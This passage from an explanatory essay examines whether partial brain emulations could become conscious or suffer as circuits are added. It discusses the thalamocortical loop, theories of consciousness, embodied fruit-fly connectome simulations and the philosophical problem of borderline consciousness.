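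Names can mislead in the same way. *A Focal Inactivation and Computational Study of Ventrolateral Periaqueductal Gray* uses a simulated circuit based partly on the periaqueductal grey to explain how the brain switches between dreaming and non-dreaming sleep. *Modeling homeostatic and circadian modulation of human pain sensitivity* combines a two-population sleep model with equations for how pain sensitivity varies over the day. Neither model includes the circuits that would make an experience unpleasant.

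### Leaving out the circuits for good and bad feelings

Modellers could deliberately build the arousal system without the periaqueductal grey and the regions that work with it, much as Sandberg suggested leaving out pain signals. This would be difficult because arousal and valence share much of their anatomy. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagal Nerve Stimulation and Disorders of Consciousness* counts the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey as part of the arousal system. *The Brainstem in Emotion* describes the serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline pathways as a single network for valence, arousal and reward.

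Experiments on animals give some idea of the omission's likely effects. Destroying about 60% of the dopamine neurons in rats' periaqueductal grey reduced waking by 20%. When researchers inhibited dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice, the mice stayed awake for much less time after encountering tasty food, a potential mate or the smell of a predator. Blocking glutamate release from the parabrachial nucleus had little effect on ordinary waking, but made mice less likely to wake when carbon dioxide built up. An emulation with similar omissions might have a fairly normal pattern of sleep and waking, but fail to wake or stay awake in response to things that matter for a mouse's survival or reproduction.

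It might also do very little while awake. Mice that can't make dopamine are awake and respond to stimuli, but they move little and soon die without treatment. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite animals that stayed awake after damage to the periaqueductal grey, but with an "affective blank stare". This might not matter much for a study of how visual cortex detects edges, but it would ruin a study of pain, addiction, fear or learning from reward.

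If feeling arises in the cortex, leaving out the periaqueductal grey could even make pain worse, because an emulation that kept the anterior cingulate would, like the pain assembloid, lack one of the brain's natural ways of suppressing pain. Modellers who want to be cautious under both theories would also have to leave out the cingulate and the incoming pain signals. Removing the signals alone isn't enough because, as Birch points out, people with phantom pain can hurt without any injury to the part that seems to hurt.

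## Loops between thalamus and cortex

Signals from every sense except smell reach the cortex through the thalamus, as do many of the brainstem's arousal signals, and the cortex sends a large projection back. A modeller who already has a simulated cortex is therefore likely to add a thalamus next. According to dendritic integration theory, adding it makes experience possible. Recurrent processing theory may imply that the risk of experience begins earlier, with a single simulated sensory area. Under global workspace theory, the risk begins when many areas start to share information, with or without a thalamus.

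### How the circuit works

A first-order nucleus of the thalamus receives its main input from outside the cortex, usually from a sense organ. The lateral geniculate nucleus, for example, passes signals from the retina to primary visual cortex, mostly to layer 4. A higher-order nucleus receives its main input from large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex and passes it to other cortical areas. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, describe an experiment in which activity stopped spreading from the primary touch area to the secondary one when researchers chemically silenced the thalamic nucleus between them.

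Thalamic cells also differ in where their fibres end. Some send fibres to a small patch of the cortex's middle layers. Others, called matrix or non-specific cells, have fibres that spread widely and end in the top and bottom layers. Many thalamic nuclei contain both kinds.

A second return projection, from layer 6, excites thalamic cells directly but also inhibits them through the reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory cells around the thalamus. *Corticothalamic feedback locally modulates network state* (2025) reports that the net effect depends on how aroused the animal is. In *Corticothalamic gating of population auditory thalamocortical transmission in mouse*, the auditory cortex's normally all-or-nothing responses became graded when the experimenters silenced layer 6 cells or the reticular nucleus, but not when they silenced layer 5 cells.

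A cortical column on its own has recurrent connections, but most of its signals stay local and return within milliseconds. A thalamic loop connects the column to distant areas and lets the brainstem change how the column responds. It also adds a slow component, because thalamic cells tend to fire a burst of spikes after a period of inhibition.

### A late response that depends on the thalamus

Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, gave brief electric pulses to the motor or touch cortex of mice. They recorded from 30 electrodes on the skull and hundreds of sites inside the brain. In resting mice, a pulse to the deep layers, which project to the thalamus, produced a regular sequence:

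1. Cortical neurons near the electrode fired after about 4 milliseconds, and thalamic neurons after about 11.
2. Both groups fell silent, the thalamus for about 75 milliseconds and the cortex for about 125.
3. The thalamic neurons began firing again at about 148 milliseconds, often in bursts.
4. The cortical neurons followed at about 184 milliseconds.

Pulses to the upper layers seldom produced the second round of firing, and the late wave at the skull disappeared under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Claar's team inferred from the timing that the thalamus drives the late response, but did not test this by interfering with the thalamus.

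In *Thalamic feedback shapes brain responses evoked by cortical stimulation*, Russo, Claar and colleagues (2024) interrupted the loop by using light to activate the reticular nucleus, which silenced the thalamic relay cells for 50 milliseconds at a chosen moment. Silencing them from 75 milliseconds after the pulse to the cortex delayed the late peak in the cortex's electrical field by 31 milliseconds, and silencing them from 125 milliseconds delayed it by 77. The rebound in cortical spiking was delayed less, by 8 and 39 milliseconds. Inhibiting the motor cortex instead delayed that rebound by 9 and 25 milliseconds, so the two interventions differ less clearly in the spikes than in the field. But thalamic neurons resumed firing before cortical ones in every version of the experiment, which makes it likely that the rebound starts in the thalamus.

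A model of the cortex alone should therefore fail to reproduce the late response. If it succeeds, the modeller should suspect that something in the model is producing an effect that the thalamus produces in a real brain.

The late response is a poor guide to how conscious an animal is. Claar's mice averaged 55 at rest, 40 while running and 14 under anaesthesia on a version of the perturbational complexity index (PCI) that can exceed 1. Running mice are presumably no less conscious than resting ones, but their thalamic cells burst less. Attaching a thalamus to a simulated cortex could likewise raise the cortex's PCI partly by adding a rebound.

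It is less certain that the same circuit works this way in people. Claar and colleagues wrote that the two clear peaks they saw in mice are not apparent in human responses to magnetic pulses, but Russo and colleagues found the responses of mice and people remarkably similar. In 12 volunteers, the late response shrank from 1.37 to 0.77 microvolts when they squeezed a ball, much as it did in mice that ran. However, nobody silenced the volunteers' thalamus to test whether the late response depended on it.

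### Could one sensory area be enough?

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory divides the brain's response to an image into two phases. The first, a fast sweep from lower to higher visual areas, is unconscious. In the second, feedback from the higher areas to the lower ones makes the viewer conscious of the image. Aru and colleagues describe this theory as purely cortical. It requires neither the frontal lobes nor a loop through the thalamus.

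In 1998 Lamme and colleagues reported that neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex respond more strongly to a figure than to its background, an effect they attributed to feedback. Under anaesthesia this difference disappeared, although the neurons still responded to lines at their preferred angles. One explanation is that anaesthesia stops experience by stopping feedback. If so, a simulated visual cortex with working feedback would have what matters for experience, even if a modeller had set its waking state by hand.

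The theory, read literally, implies that a few simulated visual areas could be conscious, or even a single area if feedback between its layers counts. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued in 2007 that most theories of consciousness have a similar problem, because networks of fewer than ten neurons could meet their requirements. Lamme acknowledged in a 2018 essay that many theories seem to imply consciousness in very simple systems and even lifeless objects. He asked whether to accept this or to look for a missing ingredient that would set a lower limit on how simple a conscious system can be.

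A defender could also say that feedback distinguishes seen from unseen images only in a brain that already meets other conditions for consciousness. This claim is more plausible, and experiments on whole brains can't support anything stronger. But it makes the theory much less useful for judging fragments, because somebody still has to specify the other conditions.

### Workspace theory and the 2025 test

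In global workspace theory, broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden increase in activity across prefrontal, parietal and higher sensory areas. Information that doesn't trigger ignition stays unconscious. The thalamus has only a minor role in the theory. On this account, emulating a sensory column with a thalamus attached would carry no risk of consciousness. The risk would begin when frontal and parietal areas were connected to sensory ones strongly enough for ignition.

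Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested part of this account in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), an experiment on 256 people that also challenged integrated information theory. Participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when each picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 electrodes in patients' prefrontal cortex detected the first burst, but none showed the predicted pair.

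The team could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% for activity further back in the brain. They could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was turned, although participants could see this clearly. An exploratory analysis was more favorable to workspace theory, since it found brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas at about the right time. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

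These results slightly weaken the case for waiting until the frontal areas are attached before worrying that an emulation might experience something. If people can see a face's orientation without their prefrontal cortex representing it, sensory areas may contribute more to conscious experience than workspace theory allows. The results don't show that sensory areas are enough for experience, because finding information in an area doesn't show that the area would experience anything on its own.

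The predictions concerned only the cortex, so the test provides little evidence about whether a thalamus is necessary. Neuroscience News (2025) describes a separate study with electrodes in people's brains, in which some higher-order thalamic nuclei became active before the prefrontal cortex during a visual task. That order is consistent with a larger role for the thalamus, but it doesn't prove that the thalamus started the experience.

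### Coupling the two ends of a neuron

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum's dendritic integration theory starts from one type of cell, the layer 5 pyramidal neuron. Branches near its cell body receive signals from the senses and lower cortical areas. A long trunk connects the cell body to other branches near the cortex's surface, and these receive feedback from higher areas and non-specific thalamic cells. When both sets of branches are active at about the same time, the neuron is much more likely to fire a burst.

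A toy formula shows the idea:

output = B × (1 + cA)

B is the firing rate that the lower input would cause alone, A is the upper input, and c is how strongly the two ends of the neuron are coupled. If B is 10 spikes per second, A is 1 and c is 2, the neuron fires 30 times per second. If c is 0, it fires 10 times per second, even though the feedback still arrives. The theory holds that consciousness requires this coupling and that the thalamus helps to control it.

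Suzuki and Larkum (2020) used light to activate the upper branches of pyramidal neurons in mice. The cell bodies responded in awake mice but hardly did under several anaesthetics, and silencing a higher-order thalamic nucleus similarly weakened this response. AlphaGalileo's *The brain shapes what we feel in real time* (2025) reports that input from this part of the thalamus makes pyramidal neurons more sensitive without driving them directly. Aru and colleagues describe mice that learned to lick when they felt a whisker move. Stimulating the upper branches sometimes made the mice lick when nothing had touched them.

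The mice may have felt an imaginary touch, as Aru and colleagues suggest, or they may only have become more inclined to lick. Mice can't report what they felt, so they can't tell us which explanation is right.

Aru and colleagues predict that cortical processing is unconscious unless layer 5 neurons connect it to the non-specific thalamus. If so, neither a disconnected hemisphere nor the Fugaku mouse cortex would be conscious, since both lack a thalamus. Even with a thalamus, the Fugaku model would probably still not be conscious, because its neurons have passive branches, which can't generate the calcium spikes that amplify input to the upper end of a real cell.

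The predicted condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, so a circuit that met it might still feel nothing. A modeller could also set c by hand, as with a fixed arousal setting, so the thalamus would be replaceable if only the coupling matters.

### Waking monkeys, and helping patients

In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (2020), Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues kept two macaques under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours and then stimulated the thalamus electrically. Their main target was the central lateral nucleus, which receives arousal signals from the brainstem and connects with frontal and parietal cortex. In some cases, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached with their arms while still receiving the anaesthetic. The effects mostly ended soon after the stimulation did.

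About a quarter of the stimulations at 50 pulses per second (55 of 226) reached the team's threshold for success. Stimulation worked best near the centre of the nucleus. At the sites that worked, 50 pulses per second reliably roused the monkeys, but 2, 10 and 200 did not. Successful stimulation also made neurons in the deep layers of the parietal cortex fire faster and partly restored communication between parietal and frontal areas.

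Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues also roused anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the thalamus, and saw more activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex (*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, 2022). *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) reports that their stimulation mainly reached the centromedian nucleus. Redinbaugh and colleagues had found that nucleus less effective than the central lateral nucleus, so it is still unsettled which one is better to stimulate.

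The effect of stimulating the thalamus also depends on the frequency. *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus* (2015) reports that in rats, stimulation at 10 pulses per second suppressed activity in touch cortex, while stimulation at 40 and 100 increased it. The review *Thalamus and consciousness* (2025) reports that stimulating the central lateral nucleus in an awake primate caused episodes resembling absence seizures. A simulated thalamus could therefore move a cortex away from a waking state as well as towards one.

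The best-known human case is a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a brain injury. Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported in 2007 that he responded more and controlled his limbs better when they stimulated his central thalamus than when the stimulation was off. He was already conscious to some degree, so his case does not show that stimulating the thalamus can start experience where there was none.

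The monkey experiments come closer to showing this, assuming the anaesthetised monkeys were unconscious and the roused ones were conscious. They still don't decide between the theories, because a workspace theorist can point to the restored communication between frontal and parietal areas, and a dendritic theorist can point to the deep-layer neurons. Stimulating the thalamus also isn't the only way to wake an anaesthetised animal. Redinbaugh and colleagues cite work in which stimulating the frontal cortex with a drug that mimics acetylcholine woke anaesthetised rodents.

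### Simulations that include a thalamus

Blue Brain also built the model of the touch thalamus that runs on random spikes in place of cortical signals. Its roughly 14,000 detailed neurons, some of them from the reticular nucleus, produce rebound bursts and sleep spindles, but the model has no loop with the cortex. A 2023 model of mouse motor cortex by Salvador Dura-Bernal and colleagues contains over 10,000 neurons and receives thalamic input, but its output doesn't change that input.

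The same group's model of macaque auditory cortex does include the loop, connecting a column of over 12,000 neurons to the auditory thalamus in both directions. It also includes the reticular nucleus and matrix cells. Its activity resembles recordings from living macaques at rest and during bursts of noise. Because it has only one cortical area, it lacks the feedback between areas that most recurrent processing theorists have in mind, and it can't broadcast information to other areas.

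Another auditory model, from *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, focuses on the neurons. It gives layer 5 cells separate compartments and calcium spikes to explain a brain wave that appears when people notice a sound. The paper presents its results as consistent with dendritic integration theory, though the mechanism could also serve workspace or recurrent processing theory. The mechanism is the amplification Aru and colleagues care about, but the thalamic input comes from outside the model.

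Müller, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes*, simulated the cortex and thalamus on a larger scale. They imitated propofol's effects, then reversed them by stimulating the matrix cells, as Redinbaugh's team had done in monkeys. This restored only a pattern of activity associated with consciousness, though they call it recovering consciousness in the paper's highlights.

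The table shows the first step that each theory gives a reason to worry about, assuming that software can feel.

| Theory | First risky step | Need for a thalamus | Closest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, read literally | A single sensory area with working feedback | None beyond supplying input | Blue Brain's touch cortex, which has several areas |
| Recurrent processing, with other conditions | Unknown until someone names the conditions | Possibly one of the conditions | None identifiable |
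| Global workspace | Sensory, parietal and frontal areas joined so that ignition occurs | Minor | Fugaku mouse cortex, with the wiring but no demonstrated ignition |
| Dendritic integration | Cortex joined to non-specific thalamus through layer 5 cells with two active ends | Essential, unless a substitute can couple the two ends | Macaque auditory model, in part |

A laboratory that took all three theories seriously would need to start reviewing its models before it added a thalamus, because the literal version of recurrent processing theory already applies to existing models of the cortex. It would also have good reason to review the step of connecting the thalamus to the cortex. Some medial and intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus carry pain signals to the anterior cingulate, where activity tracks how unpleasant a pain is. Connecting those nuclei to a simulated cingulate would raise the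 chance of unpleasant experience, while connecting the auditory thalamus to a patch of auditory cortex would not.

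## Adding a body and a world

Even with a working thalamus, a simulated cortex receives no sensory input and controls no movement until someone connects it to a body. The body may be a robot or a virtual animal in a virtual world. People call either result "embodied", which can mean three things. With input and output, sensors send signals to the circuit, and the circuit's activity drives muscles or motors. In a closed loop, what the circuit does also changes what it senses next. With bodily regulation, the system has a body that can starve, overheat or break, and it acts to prevent this. A burglar alarm has input and output. A robot vacuum cleaner has a closed loop when it steers around furniture, and a limited form of bodily regulation when it returns to its charger.

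### Who thinks a body is necessary

Sensorimotor theories make the closed loop central. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing something involves practical knowledge of how the view would change if one moved. On this view, a sponge feels soft because it gives way when pressed. If they are right, a simulated cortex that receives recorded whisker signals isn't feeling a whisker, because nothing it does can change the recording.

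Agency-based views require a system to pursue goals and learn from the results. Butlin and Long's checklist for AI systems includes this requirement, and separately lists having a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs. An emulation with a virtual body could satisfy both.

Seth's account has the most demanding requirements. Seth's 2021 book *Being You* starts from the brain's job of keeping quantities like temperature and blood oxygen within the narrow range the body can survive. The brain has no direct access to these quantities, so it continually predicts them from signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and acts to keep them on target. Seth thinks emotions and moods are what this process feels like from the inside, so a feeling is good or bad depending on how well the regulation is going.

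In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. A virtual body with an energy level would probably not meet this condition. If the level reaches zero, the program stops only because the modeller wrote that rule, and the computer is unharmed. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In that case, a machine might have some of them without being alive.

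### Experience with the loop broken

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare while they kept him breathing. Afterwards he described what had happened and said his mind had stayed clear throughout.

Curare blocks only output, and Smith could still hear and feel. Dreaming also removes most of the input. In REM sleep the brainstem paralyses most of the body and little from the surroundings enters the dream, yet the dream can be very vivid. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that dreamers rely on what they learned while awake, and that the dream scene changes when they seem to move. This is a fair answer, but it requires only a history of having a body, which is Croxford and Bayne's weaker condition. A copy of an adult brain might inherit that history.

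None of this counts against Seth's view, because Smith's heart kept beating and a sleeper's brain still regulates breathing and temperature. Testing the view would require a brain with no body to regulate, such as an island of awareness. Seth co-wrote the paper that proposed such islands, which is consistent with his view because they would still be living tissue.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

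Joining a brain model to a body has gone furthest in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female's brain. Every one is the same point neuron. Its voltage v, in millivolts, rests at −52 and follows

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

with time in milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 for each synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v reaches −45. By these equations, one incoming spike raises v by at most about 16% of the jump in g, so a neighbour needs roughly 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire with a single spike. Weaker connections have to add up.

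The synapse counts came from the connectome, and the signs came from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. The team took the other values from earlier work on flies and adjusted only the 0.275, choosing it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

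With that one setting, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on living flies. This figure slightly overstates the model's success, because 106 of the predictions concerned whether activating a particular type of cell would extend the proboscis, and only 14 types did. Always answering "no" would have been right for 87% of those, against 95% for the model. On the other predictions the model scored 84%, which is still impressive for a brain of identical neurons. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run when the strengths were correct. The digital sphinx had no such control.

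For welfare, the model's inactivity matters more than its accuracy. Its neurons never fire without input, and even strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 of them, about 0.4% of the total. The model also lacks neuromodulation. The team classed dopamine and serotonin neurons as excitatory, so a cell that might signal reward or punishment in a living fly only briefly excites the neurons it connects to. Hunger changes how a living fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, but the model doesn't include hunger, so the simulated fly always responds as if it were equally hungry.

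### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
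3. Software reads a handful of output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom". A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body.
4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The loop is closed, but the brain model contributes very little to it. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Eon's fly also lacks the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons coordinate the legs of a living fly.

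Eon Systems acknowledged most of this despite claiming to have uploaded a fly. The company called the fly's visual activity "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour, and said internal state, hormones and learning were largely missing.

So the fly has input, output and a closed loop, but no bodily regulation. Its taste neurons steer it towards food even though its body never runs low on anything.

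### The tormented fly

Six months later, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of about 166,700 neurons that includes the nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, the neck was intact, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the legs.

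Anyone can download the map, and within days hobbyists had connected simulations of it to Minecraft, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, a virtual-reality rhythm game. Gizmodo (2026) describes a version of Doom in which damage to the player stimulates two of the fly's dopamine cells "as reinforcement".

Some people felt sorry for the fly. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that one commenter, after watching it fly around a glass room in Minecraft, asked others to imagine being a simulated fly that can't smell anything. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) thinks it unlikely that anyone is "trapped and tormented" in the software. Webb's complaint is about disrespect, since the connectome comes from a living animal and some distant descendant of the software might be sentient. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop.

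In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) answered a Reddit user's similar worry about torture by saying that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber version's developer said that it had overtrained on one track, and it made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections, which makes the fly's original wiring irrelevant.

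These arguments about fidelity are convincing. A virtual fly's success at a game is little evidence that anything like a fly's brain is controlling it. The arguments also remove much of the reason to worry, because Sandberg's principle of analogy applies to a system only as far as it resembles the original.

However, inferring from low fidelity that these models are not conscious assumes that consciousness requires something they lack. That can't simply be a loop through the outside world, because dreamers hardly have one either. The models' lack of arousal, neuromodulation and spontaneous activity is a better reason, though it wouldn't persuade someone who thought any recurrent activity was enough for experience. Mineault is very probably right that the present models aren't conscious, but we would need a new argument to conclude the same about a better model.

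At least one hobby project already closes the loop. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that takes input from a webcam and drives the legs of a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. The simulation uses the same simple neurons as Shiu's model. It would be strange to start worrying that a virtual fly has feelings because it gained a webcam and motion sensors. This suggests that the missing loop was never the main reason for thinking that virtual flies feel nothing.

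Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, thought that an accurate emulation might well be conscious and called for early ethical guidelines. Collins cites integrated information theory in support, which is odd, because under that theory an ordinary computer wouldn't share the insect's experience however accurate the program was. Collins would also add models of the muscles, sense organs and hormones, and expected the hormones to be among the hardest to model.

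Virtual flies might also benefit living ones. Braathen, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoped they might replace the billions of flies used in laboratories, but became less confident after reading Eon's list of limitations. The two concerns conflict, since a model good enough to replace a living fly in experiments would also be more plausibly able to feel.

### Damage, hunger and appearances

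Things can go wrong with a body, and the most obvious way for a system to register this is a damage signal, like the one in the Doom fly. That signal stimulates dopamine cells from a cluster that helps living flies learn to avoid smells paired with electric shocks, so they were a sensible choice. But under Shiu's rules, their firing would only excite other neurons unless the programmer added a way for it to change connections. Even with that change, the fly might learn to avoid damage, as DishBrain's cultures came to avoid random pulses in their closed loop, without anything feeling bad to it.

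Unmet needs are a different kind of risk because they can last. Suppose a modeller gives a virtual fly an energy store E that starts at E₀ and runs down, and a hunger signal

H = 1 − E/E₀

that drives its search for food. A living fly with nothing to eat dies within days. The virtual one reaches H = 1 and stays there for as long as the program runs, which could be months if nobody is watching. In present models this would just be a number stuck at its maximum. In a system that could feel hunger, it would be one of the worst things a modeller could do by accident. The precaution is cheap: stop the run automatically if H stays high.

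A body also changes what people believe about a system, whether or not it changes what the system feels. Seth notes that people attribute emotions more readily to things with faces. Eon's fly cleans its antennae in a lifelike way because of its trained controllers, so a viewer who takes the grooming as a sign of feeling is responding to the body model. Overlooking feeling in a system without a body could be a worse mistake. A simulated midbrain with no body can't flinch or cry out, so it would get no sympathy, although under the subcortical theory of feeling it is far more likely to feel something than the fly is.

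### A body without valence, and valence without a body

Suppose someone connects the Blue Brain touch cortex to a robot's hand and the robot crushes one of its fingers. As with a simulated burn, the cortex would probably register the injury without any unpleasantness, so no one would be hurt. On views that count thwarted aims as harm, it would also matter whether the system was trying to do something with the hand.

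The reverse case is more dangerous. A modeller might simulate the hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey without a body and set every signal from the missing body to zero, assuming that zero is neutral. That is true of some signals. For example, the sensors that detect low blood oxygen fire more as oxygen falls, so zero input from them indicates enough oxygen. But fat cells release a hormone called leptin, and the hypothalamus responds to a lack of it as it would to starvation. People born unable to make leptin are constantly hungry, however much they eat. A detailed simulated hypothalamus with its leptin input at zero could therefore be in a state that corresponds to extreme hunger, with no way to eat.

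To avoid this, the modeller would have to set each input to the value it has in a healthy, well-fed animal. A good simulated body would supply those values by itself, so adding one could make suffering less likely in a fragment that already has a valence system.

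## Acting when no sharp line marks the start of experience

Modellers can join two simulated fragments as gradually as they like. A team attaching a simulated thalamus to a simulated cortex could add one synapse at a time, or add every connection at a thousandth of its natural strength and raise them all to full strength in a thousand steps. At first, the simulated cortex very probably feels nothing. If the team keeps adding parts until it has emulated a whole mouse brain, the result may well feel something, yet no single step seems big enough to make the difference.

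Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually does.

### Degrees, dimensions and borderline cases

Someone who thinks experience would begin gradually might mean that consciousness comes in degrees, so that one system can be more conscious than another. They might mean that it has several dimensions that vary separately, as fitness does when a weightlifter and a marathon runner are both fit but neither is fitter overall. Or they might mean that it has borderline cases, as baldness does. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it.

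A property can have degrees but no borderline cases, or borderline cases but no degrees. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, gives examples of both. People can have more or less money, but anyone with even a penny has some. A piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle, but a truck is no more of a vehicle than a bicycle.

In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against ranking people on a single scale of "levels" of consciousness, from coma to full wakefulness, and proposed several dimensions instead. A vivid dreamer may experience more than a drowsy patient but have less control over what happens next, so neither is clearly at a higher level. This view doesn't commit them to borderline cases, and Hohwy says in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* that a person is "always either conscious or not conscious". If consciousness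 does have several dimensions, a single score such as PCI can't fully rank a set of half-joined brains.

Andrew Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the main objections to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees fail, and that most theories of consciousness imply it, though the answer depends on which theory is true. Lee and Mankowitz say in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that it also makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) denies this. Someone going under anaesthetic may be only half awake, but being half awake still definitely feels like something.

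The degree and dimensions of experience matter for welfare mostly because they affect how much a system could suffer. Borderline cases are harder because it is unclear whether there is anyone to harm.

### The argument over a sharp line

Schwitzgebel starts from four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. Few people accept either of the first two, which leaves a sharp line or borderline cases. Most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that varies gradually, such as how widely a brain shares information, so Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases.

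Brains don't seem to change the way freezing water does, with many properties changing together at a sharp line. Waking up is fairly sudden, for example, but people have experiences in dreams before they wake. Experience could still switch on suddenly while little else in the brain changes, but then it would hardly affect what the brain does.

The line could instead mark the arrival of a tiny flicker of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny". But it is hard to find an animal that would have only a flicker. A lizard can distinguish many things by sight, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Similarly, a simulated visual cortex responds differently to edges at many angles before anyone attaches a thalamus. If attaching one made the cortex conscious, its first experience might be quite detailed, so modellers can't assume it would be too slight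 to matter.

The main argument for a sharp line is that nobody can imagine a borderline case of consciousness. Michael Antony holds that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to picture a series running from clear non-cases through borderline ones to clear cases. With consciousness this seems impossible, because any half-experience we picture is already an experience. Jonathan Simon argues that no description could show a competent speaker that a case is borderline. A purely physical description leaves the question open, and a description of a sound fading into silence is compatible with hearing stopping at an exact moment.

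According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye once accepted that consciousness has borderline cases, but now sees the appeal of both accepting and denying them. He proposes that all matter has a basic property, "consciousness*", which has no borderline cases, though it can still be vague whether an animal's matter has the arrangement needed for ordinary consciousness. This provides a sharp line, but with the serious drawback that every electron has something akin to consciousness.

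Schwitzgebel replies that people who ask what a borderline state is like want a definite answer, and by definition there isn't one. A schoolchild's inability to picture 3i sheep is likewise no objection to imaginary numbers. The reply is convincing, but it shows only that borderline cases are possible. The argument that they exist depends on theories with a gradual basis, so it doesn't apply to integrated information theory, whose exclusion postulate gives every subject a definite border. On most other theories, some half-joined brains would probably be borderline. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that this could happen in an artificial system if, for example, information "ignited" only partly, becoming available to some processes and not others.

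David Papineau describes a different kind of vagueness, which concerns what the word "conscious" refers to. Suppose a community has always used one word for whale oil, and traders then introduce a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. There may be no fact about whether the old word covers it. Papineau thinks there may similarly be no fact about whether "conscious" refers to a state of neurons or to the function those neurons perform. Birch makes a similar point in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. If they are right, a perfect emulation of a whole brain could be as indeterminate a case as a half-finished one, and joining more circuits would not resolve it. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is this unclear.

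### Does the fading qualia argument apply?

The best-known argument about gradual change in a brain comes from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers imagines a person watching a basketball game and a silicon robot whose parts affect one another exactly as the person's neurons do. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the robot feels nothing. Replacing the person's neurons one by one with silicon parts would turn the person into the robot.

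Somewhere along the way, the person's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off, unlike anything in the known laws of nature. If it faded, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see pale pink where the original person saw bright red. But Joe's brain works just as the original did, so Joe says and believes that the players' shirts are bright red. Joe would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the robot has the same experiences as the person.

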